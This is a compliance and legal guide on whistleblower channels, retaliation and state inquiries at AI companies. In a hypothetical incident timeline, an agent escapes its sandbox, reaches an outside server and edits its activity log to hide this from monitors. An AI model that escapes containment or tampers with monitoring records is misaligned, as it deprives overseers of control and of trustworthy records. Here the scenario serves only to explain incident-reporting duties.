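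That approach suits honest disagreements, but not a report that the company broke its own published promises. OpenAI's list of safety concerns includes noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its safety commitments, while *intentional* violations of its AI safety policies count as misconduct. From January 1, 2027, a large frontier developer that fails to follow its published framework, even unintentionally, violates the RAISE Act. Companies should therefore properly investigate any report that alleges a breach of law or of a published commitment, and put their findings in writing.

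Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three routes for staff: an emergency alert system, a forum for suggesting safety improvements, and the anonymous channel for breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Specialized routes can be faster, but workers have to classify their own concerns correctly. A single form, with staff who sort the reports afterward, is easier to use under stress.

Many reports will contain both a workplace complaint and a safety concern. For example, "My manager shouted at me when I said the sandbox was leaking" could easily be sent to HR as a personality clash. The company should open two cases so that it can investigate the leak without waiting for interviews about the manager's behavior.

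### Technical triage

Triage means deciding how urgent a report is and who should handle it. The first technical person to read the report should find out whether the system is still running, what it can access, whether anyone has been hurt, whether the system exposed personal data, and whether the model hid what it did. The answers determine which legal deadlines may apply.

The person who reads the reports should be an on-call engineer from outside the team in question who can pause a system without asking the manager who wants to launch it. A company with few experts can keep an outside consultant on retainer, but the consultant will need a confidentiality agreement and secure access to logs before the first emergency.

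OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a report that is too vague. With two-way contact, the company can ask which system the reporter means and when she saw the problem. It should close a vague case only after giving her a fair chance to reply, and reopen it if she writes back later.

### Taking a concern to the board

Companies could easily misapply SB 53's rule on informing directors quarterly. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) describes the duty as sharing summaries. The statute requires the company to share "the disclosures and responses" themselves, so a slide that reads "four reports, all closed" is probably not enough. Directors should see the substance of each report and the company's response, without details that would identify an anonymous reporter.

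If a report accuses a director or officer, the company's quarterly duty to share reports does not apply to that person. The text doesn't forbid the company from sharing the report with them, so the company's own policy should forbid it.

A quarter is also too long to wait in an emergency. The policy should require a same-day call to a named independent director if the company may have had a critical safety incident, a report accuses a senior executive, or management overrules a safety engineer who wants to stop a system. OpenAI's reviewers may escalate a concern to the board's Safety and Security Committee, but AIWI found no direct way for a dissatisfied worker to do so. Letting someone who reports a concern appeal once to a director would add little burden.

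Large frontier developers must also send DIGIT, the state's AI office, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) sets the default interval for these summaries at three months. Whoever writes the summary should first read that quarter's reports from the internal channel, because a summary that describes internal agents as well contained would look very bad if the channel held unanswered complaints that they were not.

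### Deadlines and records

OpenAI aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days and to give an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. It also tells the reporter when the case is resolved. For safety concerns, OpenAI promises to follow up and to say when the review has ended, but its policy sets no deadlines. AIWI notes that the policy also doesn't commit OpenAI to SB 53's monthly updates for covered employees, though OpenAI may send them in practice.

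Acknowledging a report within two business days would be too slow for a possible RAISE Act incident. If a report arrives at 6 p.m. on a Friday, an acknowledgment at 6 p.m. on Tuesday would meet that target. But 96 hours would have passed, and the state's 72-hour deadline could have expired on Monday evening. Someone may read the report sooner, but the policy should require it. A reasonable standard for safety reports is an automatic receipt, a human reader within four hours on any day of the week, a substantive reply within a week, and monthly updates until the case closes.

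Hiring an outside vendor to receive reports doesn't give the company extra time. The vendor is probably the company's agent for that purpose, so a court could treat the company as knowing what the vendor knows. The contract should require the vendor to forward safety reports immediately.

For each report, the company should record the exact time it arrived, who read it and when, what they decided and why, and every message to the reporter. It should keep the reporter's identity, if known, in a separate file that few people can open. It should also store legal advice separately, so that it can hand over the facts without a dispute about privilege. Keeping the records for six years would cover both the Attorney General's outer limit for data breach suits and the two years a worker has to sue under Section 740.

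### What a smaller firm can copy

A 30-person company can rent an anonymous reporting platform, name two people to receive reports, send monthly updates and give its directors a written account each quarter. It doesn't need an on-call rota or a board safety committee. Reporters are easier to identify in a small team, so a small firm needs an outside recipient more than a large one does. An independent director or an employment lawyer who does no other work for the founders could fill the role.

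SB 53's channel rules cover only *large* frontier developers, but the RAISE Act's incident deadlines apply to smaller ones too. A small company that trains frontier models therefore also needs a way to get an urgent report to a decision-maker, even on a weekend.

### An escaped agent and the 72-hour clock

Suppose that in January 2027 a frontier developer is testing an agent on an ordinary coding task. The agent runs on a frontier model and should have no internet access.

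| Time | What happens | Is the 72-hour clock running? |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 9 a.m. (hour 0) | An engineer reports through the channel that the agent reached an outside server overnight. She attaches a network log. | Probably not, but the company records the time. |
| 10 a.m. (hour 1) | The on-call engineer confirms the escape, stops the agent and preserves its logs. | Probably not. |
| Noon (hour 3) | The server turns out to host software packages. Nobody was hurt and nobody is in danger. | Probably not. The separate 24-hour duty doesn't apply. |
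| 4 p.m. (hour 7) | The logs show that the agent edited its activity record to hide the connection from the company's monitors. | Arguably yes. |
| Wednesday, 9 a.m. (hour 24) | Safety staff find that the same trick would defeat the monitors on every agent the company uses internally, including those with access to model weights. | Very probably. |
| 3 p.m. (hour 30) | The incident committee decides that this was a critical safety incident. | Yes, on any reading. |
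| Thursday, 3 p.m. (hour 54) | The company files its report with DIGIT. | The company has met the deadline. |

The escape alone didn't trigger the deadline. An incident that hurts nobody counts only if it involves deception, outside a test designed to provoke it, and the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk. At 9 a.m. on Tuesday, the company knew of no deception. By 4 p.m., it knew that deception had occurred and that the test hadn't been designed to provoke it. Whether the risk had materially increased was debatable until Wednesday morning.

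The deadline depends on which of the Act's two starting points applies. The report would be due at 3 p.m. on Saturday if the clock started with the committee's decision, or at 4 p.m. on Friday if it started with the discovery of the edited record, when the company arguably had a reasonable belief. The Attorney General's office could also argue for 9 a.m. on Friday, because the company already held the incriminating record when the engineer wrote in. The company should work to the Friday 9 a.m. deadline, since nobody has tested these arguments in court yet and filing a day early has almost no downside.

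The report is short. DIGIT's form must cover the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a plain description of it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model. The company can amend the report when it learns more, so it shouldn't wait to file until it can fully explain the agent's behavior.

If the server had controlled hospital equipment and the agent had put patients in imminent danger, the company would have had 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. If the logs had shown a badly configured firewall and an agent that openly recorded its connection, the company would probably have had nothing to report under the Act. Its record of a decision not to report should include who made it and what new fact would change it. In every case, the company should tell the engineer the outcome, since she may otherwise conclude that nobody acted and write to the state herself.

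### Signs of a failing channel

Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* (2026) advises companies to review the "accessibility, awareness, and use" of their channels, but it doesn't suggest how much use is healthy. NAVEX's benchmark for 2024 was a median of 1.57 reports per 100 employees, across all industries and kinds of complaint. At that rate, a lab with 600 staff would expect about nine reports a year. If reports arrived independently, the chance of receiving none would be less than 1 in 10,000, so a year without reports would almost certainly mean that workers didn't know about the channel or didn't trust it. A firm with 40 staff would expect 0.6 reports a year and would receive none in about half of all years, so it couldn't infer much from a year without reports.

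Average closing times can hide slow safety cases. If a company closes 40 personnel complaints in 15 days each and four safety concerns in 120 days each, the overall average is about 25 days and the median is 15. The company should report the two groups separately and list every safety case open for more than 30 days.

The company should also track how many anonymous reporters answer follow-up questions. If it questions 12 of them and only three reply, either the platform is hard to return to or the first response put people off. The dates of the messages will help show which. Reporters who waited three weeks for a first question have probably stopped checking, while those told to give their job title the same day may have been scared off. A rising share of anonymous reports is harder to interpret, because it can mean that workers trust the platform more or their managers less.

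AIWI also recommends tracking retaliation and reporters' satisfaction, but satisfaction scores can miss substantive concerns. *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns* (Tamme et al., 2026) reports on a consulting firm whose employees filled in a survey and then discussed the same themes with an AI voice interviewer. In 20 to 41 percent of the 44 sessions, depending on what counted as a favorable rating, the employee gave a favorable rating and later voiced a substantive concern. The sample is small and comes from outside the AI industry, but an AI company that relies on a yearly survey score could easily miss concerns in the same way. It should also interview some of the people who have used the channel, preferably through someone outside their chain of command.

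Two further checks don't depend on anyone's opinion. In the first, a director submits a realistic test report on a Friday evening and times the response. In the second, the company asks after every incident or public resignation who knew about the problem and whether they used the channel. If five engineers knew that an agent was escaping its sandbox and none reported it, the company should find out why before it redesigns the reporting form.

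## Preventing retaliation and answering an inquiry

A company that dismisses an engineer three weeks after she reports a safety problem can lose a retaliation case even if the problem turns out not to exist. Section 740 protects reasonable mistakes, so the dispute will mostly be about why the company dismissed her. Her managers create much of the evidence about this in the weeks after her report, often in messages they write while annoyed and don't expect a jury to read.

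### What the policy should forbid

Section 740 covers threats, suspensions, demotions and discrimination "in any other manner", so a policy that mentions only dismissal is narrower than the law. AI companies can also hurt a researcher in ways that a standard employee handbook doesn't list:

| Action | How it hurts her | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving her out of a company share sale, or shrinking her next grant | At a private company, she may have no other way to turn shares into money | Written eligibility rules, fixed before the sale opens |
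| Removing her access to unreleased models, or cutting her computing budget | She can't run the experiments that her next review depends on | A security rule that applies to everyone, plus prompt review |
| Moving her off the safety team | She loses influence, and possibly some legal protection | Her written consent, or independent review |
| Warning another lab about her in private | Few companies do this work, and their leaders know each other | Only HR gives references, limited to job title and dates |
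| Asking an agency to replace a contractor | She loses the work, though nobody has formally fired her | The same review as for a dismissal |

Excluding a worker from a share sale is easy to overlook as retaliation because she keeps all her shares. But if a company excludes a researcher with $1.5 million in vested shares from a sale, and the price halves before the next one, she loses $750,000.

In California, if the company moves a researcher to a product team, she may also lose SB 53's special protection for safety staff before her next report.

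The policy should also protect people whom managers wrongly suspect of reporting, because Section 740 may not cover them. Firing one of them will frighten colleagues as much as firing the actual whistleblower would.

The policy should also cover complaints unrelated to AI safety. Pospis Law's *NY Labor Law § 740 Whistleblower Claim, Based on Termination Following Complaint* (2026) describes a May 2026 decision in which a New York court let a Section 740 claim proceed against Koneksa Health. A former employee alleged that the company fired him for complaining that someone had spiked a female colleague's drink. Companies with staff in Europe also need to cover reports of violations of the EU's AI Act, which the EU's whistleblower directive protects from August 2, 2026, according to Cleary Gottlieb.

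### Training managers and notifying staff

Section 740 protects reports made to a supervisor, so any manager may receive a protected report in casual conversation, and a careless reply can become evidence. According to Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026), an executive at Chartwell Pharmaceuticals who reported unsafe manufacturing was told to "mind his own business", and a federal judge treated that remark as direct evidence of hostility when refusing to dismiss his retaliation claim.

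When a worker raises a concern, managers need only thank her, write down what she said, send it to the internal channel the same day, and tell her who will reply. They should not investigate the concern themselves, ask whether she has told anyone outside the company, or speculate about her motives in a chat message. A role-play in which an engineer interrupts a launch meeting to raise a concern will teach this better than slides about the statute.

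The training should also reach the people who allocate computing power, run share sales, control system access and answer calls from recruiters, because they can take most of the actions in the table even if they don't manage anyone.

Workplace posters and SB 53 notices describe workers' rights in general. A worker who has just made a report also needs a personal notice that names someone outside her chain of command to contact if she is treated differently. The company should also send her manager a notice not to change her pay, duties or access without review, but only if he already knows about the report, because the notice would otherwise reveal it.

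On the day a worker reports a concern, the company should save a record of her pay, shares, access, duties and latest performance rating. Someone should compare that record with her position after one, three and six months, because she may not realize, for example, that her computing budget is now half of everyone else's.

### Independent review of adverse decisions

For two years after a worker makes a report, someone outside her chain of command should review any decision to dismiss, demote or transfer her, cut her pay or remove her access. Two years is also how long she has to sue under Section 740. The reviewer must be able to block the decision, because a reviewer who can only comment will mostly produce evidence that the company ignored a warning. At a small firm, an outside employment lawyer can do the review.

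The reviewer has to know who has made reports, but retaliation becomes easier as more people learn a reporter's name. One solution is to send the reviewer every proposed adverse decision, whoever it concerns, and to let only the reviewer see the list of reporters. Managers then can't tell from a review whether the employee made a report. Anonymous reporters won't be on the list, but the reviewer can check whether a decision affects someone who works on a system named in an open report.

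The reviewer should ask who made the decision, what they knew, when the problem first appeared in writing, and how the company treated others who did the same thing. Courts consider evidence on these same points.

### How a worker proves retaliation

Section 740 doesn't set out the steps of proof, so courts often borrow them from discrimination law. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, describes three steps in discrimination cases. The worker presents a basic case, the employer gives a lawful reason for its action, and the worker must then prove that the reason is a pretext, meaning a cover for the real one.

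Some federal whistleblower laws make retaliation easier to prove. In a railroad worker's case against CSX, the Second Circuit held that he didn't have to show a retaliatory motive, because the rail safety statute uses the same test of causation as Sarbanes-Oxley. The court also abandoned its earlier rule that suspicious timing could never be enough to get such a case to a jury. A company that sells securities should therefore prepare for a test more favorable to the worker than the one New York courts may apply.

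A manager can't retaliate against a worker for a report he doesn't know about. A federal judge in Manhattan dismissed a retaliation claim against the real estate company Compass because the worker hadn't alleged that the defendants knew of her harassment complaints, as Pospis Law's *Title VII Retaliation Claim Dismissed; Knowledge of Sexual Harassment Complaints Lacking* (2025) reports. But an executive's ignorance of a report is an unreliable defense. Federal courts in New York have sometimes found it enough that the company as a whole knew, and a manager who knows about a report can give a biased account to an executive who doesn't.

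**Timing.** A short gap between report and punishment makes retaliation more plausible, but an obvious lawful explanation can outweigh it. Seyfarth's *2026 Developments In Equal Pay Litigation Book* (2026) describes a teacher who complained about unequal pay less than three weeks before her employer began the investigation that led to her dismissal. She lost in the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, because the employer had concerns about how she ran her class and the person responsible for the investigation didn't know she had complained.

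If three engineers copied code to personal laptops and the company fired only the one who had reported a safety problem, it will need to explain why it treated her differently. Layoffs can also produce evidence of retaliation. Suppose a company lays off 20 of its 200 staff, including four of the five who had raised concerns. If it had chosen the 20 at random, the chance of including at least four of the five would be about 1 in 2,900. The company may have an innocent explanation, such as closing the project on which all four worked, but it should check for such patterns before a plaintiff's lawyer finds them.

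A whistleblower's retaliation claim may survive even if the employee committed real misconduct. In *Spiegel v. 226 Realty LLC* (New York Appellate Division, 2024), a hotel fired a front desk agent who had complained about windows without safety bars and a blocked fire exit. The hotel said it fired him for a hostile altercation with its owner, which an arbitrator had found was just cause. The court held that a jury could still find this reason "false, misleading, or incomplete", because the hotel had twice tried to fire him on grounds that arbitrators rejected and hadn't interviewed him about the altercation. That holding concerned his age discrimination claim, but the same evidence would help a whistleblower. The court also revived his Section 740 claim by applying the 2022 reasonable-belief standard to complaints he had made years earlier.

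### The dismissal at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, in early January 2026 after a leave of absence. TechSpot's *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT adult mode fired* reports that she had spoken out against "adult mode", a ChatGPT feature for mature conversations that Sam Altman had announced in October 2025. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says that OpenAI dismissed her within weeks of her objecting to a risky launch and raising child-safety concerns.

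OpenAI told an executive who had opposed its adult mode that it was firing her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague. In The Currency's *OpenAI executive who opposed adult mode fired for sexual discrimination*, she calls the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI praised her "valuable contributions" and said her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised.

The timing is suspicious, and her opposition was known. But a company has to act on a well-founded discrimination complaint, even against someone who has just criticized a product. To choose between the accounts, a court would want to know when the male colleague complained, what she said when interviewed, whether the investigator had any stake in the launch, and what OpenAI had done in similar cases. That evidence is in OpenAI's files, so outsiders can't tell which side is right.

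She might also have to show that her objection was legally protected, since California's general whistleblower law doesn't cover objections to a product that is merely unwise. Sayidali and colleagues, who want Congress to strengthen the law, argue that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation, and that her former colleagues will have noticed. Even a company that acted for a sound reason has reason to worry about the effect on them, and an independent investigation would give it something better to tell its staff than a denial.

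### Lawsuits against Figure AI and xAI

Robert Gruendel, Figure AI's former head of product safety, sued the robotics company in federal court in California on November 21, 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports. He says he warned executives that its humanoid robots could fracture a human skull. According to Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025), a blog post about the complaint, a review on July 29 praised his "continued growth and impact", and Figure fired him 35 days later.

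Gruendel says Figure cited a "change in business direction" when it dismissed him. After he sued, a spokesperson said Figure dismissed him for "poor performance" and called his allegations falsehoods. Both reasons could be true, but a plaintiff's lawyer will argue that the change suggests both are false. The dismissal would have been easier to defend if Figure had given the same reason in the dismissal letter that it later gave the press.

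Devin Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in 2024, sued xAI and its parent, SpaceX, in a California state court on June 9, 2026. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports his claim that co-founder Jimmy Ba fired him in September 2025, just before he was to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. Kim says that Elon Musk expected proper safety testing and that Ba flouted Musk's instructions. The companies did not immediately comment. The suit was apparently still pending in early December 2026, and no ruling on Kim's claims had been reported.

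He argues in his complaint that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed" that xAI would commit unlawful acts. He probably used that wording because California law, unlike Section 740, requires a legal violation.

Private arbitration may not keep such disputes quiet. On November 10, 2026, a federal appeals court refused to order arbitration in a suit by eight engineers who say SpaceX fired them for raising concerns about sexual harassment and discrimination (Brittain, 2026, *SpaceX must face sex-bias claims after appeals court rejects arbitration request*). But federal law gives harassment claims special protection from forced arbitration, so a safety whistleblower with an arbitration clause might not get the same result.

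### A poor review drafted before the report

Suppose an engineer in Manhattan is due for a performance review on March 20. Her manager has already saved a draft that rates her "below expectations" and cites three missed deadlines. A week later she tells him that an AI agent's test environment contains live customer passwords.

| Date | Event | What the company does and records |
|---|---|---|
| March 2 | The manager saves the draft | Nothing unusual |
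| March 9 | The engineer reports the passwords | The manager forwards the report. The independent reviewer saves the draft with its edit history. |
| March 10–17 | The reviewer checks the draft | She compares each deadline with project records, reads four colleagues' reviews and hears the engineer's side. |
| March 18 | The reviewer decides | She writes a one-page explanation and sends it to HR. |
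| March 20 | The review takes place on schedule | A different manager delivers it, and the engineer may reply in writing. |

The company doesn't have to abandon the review. In *Clark County v. Breeden* (2001), the US Supreme Court held that going ahead with a plan the employer was already considering is not evidence of retaliation. Good records also help. In November 2025 a federal judge in New York rejected a compliance specialist's claim over a bad evaluation because her employer had documented her performance problems well, according to Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2025).

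But the early date doesn't make the draft fair. If the engineer missed the third deadline because she refused to release the agent until someone removed the passwords, the company would be penalizing her for refusing to take part in a practice she reasonably believed was illegal. Section 740 protects that refusal. In that case, the reviewer should drop the third criticism and check how colleagues with two missed deadlines were rated. If they got "meets expectations", she should get the same rating.

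The edit history may show that the manager added "not a team player" on March 10. The final review should omit the phrase, but nobody should delete it from the saved draft, because that would look far worse than the remark itself. The manager may also need more training or a different role.

The draft also limits what the company can do next. If the normal response to a low rating is a three-month improvement plan, a dismissal on April 1 would be a new decision that the draft wouldn't justify. The company would need new evidence, such as proof that she had falsified test results. If it has none, it should give her the same plan others get, with goals she can meet, and have someone other than the manager she reported to judge whether she meets them.

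### Security logs and the hunt for a source

AI developers have to monitor who accesses their model weights and unreleased code. They may keep access logs, set alerts for bulk downloads and investigate when secrets appear online. New York requires employers that monitor email, internet use or similar systems to tell new hires about the monitoring in writing, obtain their acknowledgment and post a notice. The Attorney General enforces that rule, with civil penalties of up to $500 for a first offense and $3,000 for a third.

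A company's investigation is easier to defend if it starts from a loss of information and traces where the files went. Suppose an alert shows that someone copied a model's weights to an outside server at 2 a.m. Security staff should find the account responsible and cut off its access, whoever owns it. The investigation becomes a search for the whistleblower if it starts from a complaint and tries to identify who made it, for example by listing everyone who opened a memo that a state investigator has just quoted, checking who visited the whistleblower portal, or asking staff whether they have spoken to the state.

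In 2018 New York's Department of Financial Services, which now houses DIGIT, fined Barclays $15 million after the bank's chief executive tried to identify the author of anonymous letters about a senior recruit. The department has less power over AI developers than it had over Barclays as a bank. But an AI company that tried to identify an anonymous letter writer would still give a worker strong evidence of hostility.

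The hard case is a worker who has both made a report and triggered a security alert. A company can't follow Debevoise's advice to consider calling a lawyer first while someone is copying model weights out of its systems. A written rule solves most of the problem if it makes certain events suspend certain access automatically, whoever triggers them, and has the independent reviewer examine each suspension within a day. The suspension should go no further than the risk requires, so an engineer who loses access to the weights keeps her email, pay and place at meetings.

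If an employee copied eight incident files to document her complaint, the company should think hard before disciplining her. Her contract may allow the discipline, but a jury may see the copying as a pretext for retaliation. Before opening any leak investigation, the security team should write down what information left the company, how the team knows, which logs it needs and who will see the results. A lawyer who isn't defending the company against the complaint should approve the plan. If the logs accidentally reveal who made an anonymous report, the team should keep that person's name from their managers.

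A company has more freedom to look for the source of a leak to the press, because Section 740 doesn't protect such leaks. But the search may reveal that the same person also wrote to the Attorney General's office, and the company must not use that against her.

### When the Attorney General's office writes

The office may begin an inquiry with a phone call, an informal letter, a request to preserve records or a subpoena. A company should verify the message by calling the office on its published number, then give it to one lawyer who will run the response. It should take the same first steps if it only suspects a tip, perhaps because a reporter has asked about an incident that only insiders knew about.

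New York courts expect a company to **keep relevant records** once it reasonably anticipates litigation, even before a subpoena arrives. If it destroys them, a court can tell the jury to assume they were unfavorable to the company. Deliberately destroying evidence to keep it out of an expected official proceeding can be a felony.

The company should suspend automatic deletion the same day, including on chat applications and the phones that executives use for work. AI companies also have records that an ordinary legal checklist leaves out:

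- the exact version of the model, with its system instructions and the software around it
- test results, including abandoned runs
- agents' activity logs and any notes that agents wrote for themselves
- records of who could access the model, and drafts of safety statements.

A later version of a model may not reproduce the behavior, so losing the old one could leave the company unable to defend itself. Preservation can also conflict with the SHIELD Act's rule on disposing of private information. An expected inquiry is a good reason to keep the information, but the company should move it to an encrypted archive that few people can open.

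The notice telling staff to preserve records must not identify the suspected source. After a Halliburton employee reported the company's accounting to the SEC, its general counsel named him in an email telling his colleagues to preserve records, and they began to avoid him. In *Halliburton v. Administrative Review Board* (2014), a federal appeals court upheld a finding of retaliation and a $30,000 award. A safer notice names the system and dates involved and goes to everyone who might hold records.

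The people who investigate the alleged problem should not report to the whistleblower's managers or to anyone whose decisions are in question. A second team should handle any complaint of retaliation. Each team needs someone who understands AI, since a lawyer may not recognize that a log is incomplete.

The company should tell managers only what they need to know to preserve records and fix the problem. It can tell staff that they may speak to investigators, that they may decline, and that it will pay for a lawyer if they want one. It should not tell them to refuse, or ask them to report what they said.

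**Legal privilege** covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, so a lawyer should direct the investigation from the start. Under *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), it can cover interviews with ordinary employees as well as executives. Before each interview, the lawyer should explain that she represents the company, that the privilege belongs to the company, and that the company may later share what the employee says with the government. If the whistleblower has a lawyer, the company's lawyers must communicate through that lawyer.

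As with reports to the internal channel, the company should keep the technical record apart from the lawyers' analysis.

### Answering or challenging a subpoena

Section 63(12) of the Executive Law and section 349 of the General Business Law let the office subpoena documents and take sworn testimony without first proving a violation. In *Anheuser-Busch v. Abrams* (1988), the Court of Appeals required only that the office show its authority, the relevance of the material it seeks and some basis for the inquiry. A court will generally block a subpoena only if the inquiry obviously can't uncover anything legitimate or the material is utterly irrelevant to it.

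Most companies do better by negotiating. Suppose a subpoena demands every document about safety testing since 2023, and the company has 12 million agent logs. A lawyer reading one log a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need 100 years to read them all. The company could offer the final test reports within two weeks, the email of 15 named people within a month, and a sample of logs that the office helps to choose. It can use AI to sort the rest, but it shouldn't use the model under investigation, and people should check a sample of the results.

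The company should put any agreement in writing, mark trade secrets and ask the office to withhold them when responding to public records requests. It should keep a list of the privileged documents it holds back. Live passwords, instructions for making weapons and model weights need special handling, such as inspection on a secure machine at the company's premises.

If negotiation fails, the company must first ask the office to withdraw or narrow the subpoena, and can then ask a state trial court to do so. It might object that the court has no jurisdiction over it, or that complying would reveal legal advice or cost far more than the evidence could be worth. It should file its court request before the response date. Under the general rules for these subpoenas, the penalty for ignoring one is only $50 plus any damages, but the office can get a court order requiring compliance, and a company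 that defies the order is in contempt.

A challenge can damage goodwill and may draw press coverage of the investigation. It makes most sense when the company has a serious objection that a narrower request wouldn't resolve. Even then, the company can hand over the uncontested documents in the meantime.

One person with technical knowledge should check every factual answer before it goes out. The office may already have a worker's copy of the log, and a false answer about a minor incident can become the strongest part of the case against the company. The company should immediately correct any error it finds later.

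### Whether to disclose voluntarily

The RAISE Act requires incident reports and the SHIELD Act requires breach notices, so a company has a choice about reporting only when the problem is something else, such as an advertisement that overstated its testing.

For possible federal crimes, the Justice Department's presumption against prosecution gives a company a strong incentive to report itself. Debevoise explains that a company can still qualify for it after a whistleblower has gone to the department first. If the internal complaint arrived on January 11, 2027, the 120-day limit for self-reporting would expire on May 11. Prosecutors would also ask how the company uses AI, whether it assessed the risks and what controls it has. The presumption doesn't bind James, whose office has apparently published no equivalent for AI companies.

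Early disclosure to New York lets a company describe the problem and the repair together, and may earn the company some credit in a settlement. It also alerts the Attorney General's office to a case it might never have found and can share with other states. Private plaintiffs may then sue. If the company gives the office its lawyers' report, it may lose privilege over the report against those plaintiffs too, so it should normally present the facts without the report.

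A company should usually disclose a problem if customers are still at risk, or if several employees know about it and have seen nothing done. It has less reason to disclose a small error that it corrected before anyone relied on it. It should fix the problem before or when it discloses, because an apology for an ongoing problem won't be convincing. It should also know the basic facts before disclosing, though it can say which details it is still checking.

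### How inquiries end

The office can close an inquiry without action, and the public may never hear of it, so published cases make settlements and lawsuits look more common than they are. Gibson Dunn describes many public settlements in 2025 that required both payment and changes to how the business operates.

After data breaches, for example, companies paid millions of dollars in civil penalties and often accepted continuing oversight. They had to set up security programs with risk assessments, encryption, monitoring and staff training. A food delivery platform paid $16.75 million over its treatment of workers' tips. The office also shut down 26 alleged online sweepstakes casinos in New York, mainly by sending cease-and-desist letters.

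Results vary widely for companies that fight the Attorney General's office. A court entered a judgment of more than $1 billion against a merchant cash advance business, which gave small companies money in return for a share of their future sales. But the office lost an appeal in an antitrust case against a national pharmacy chain. In 2019, four years after it began investigating ExxonMobil, it also lost a securities fraud trial against the company.

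An AI company that settles will probably sign an assurance of discontinuance, and it should negotiate the terms as carefully as the payment. A promise to test "all AI systems" before release could cover even a spam filter, and no engineer can guarantee that models will be "safe." The company should ask for commitments it can measure, a monitor who understands machine learning and must protect trade secrets, and an end date for the oversight. Before signing, it should also make a named employee responsible for each commitment.
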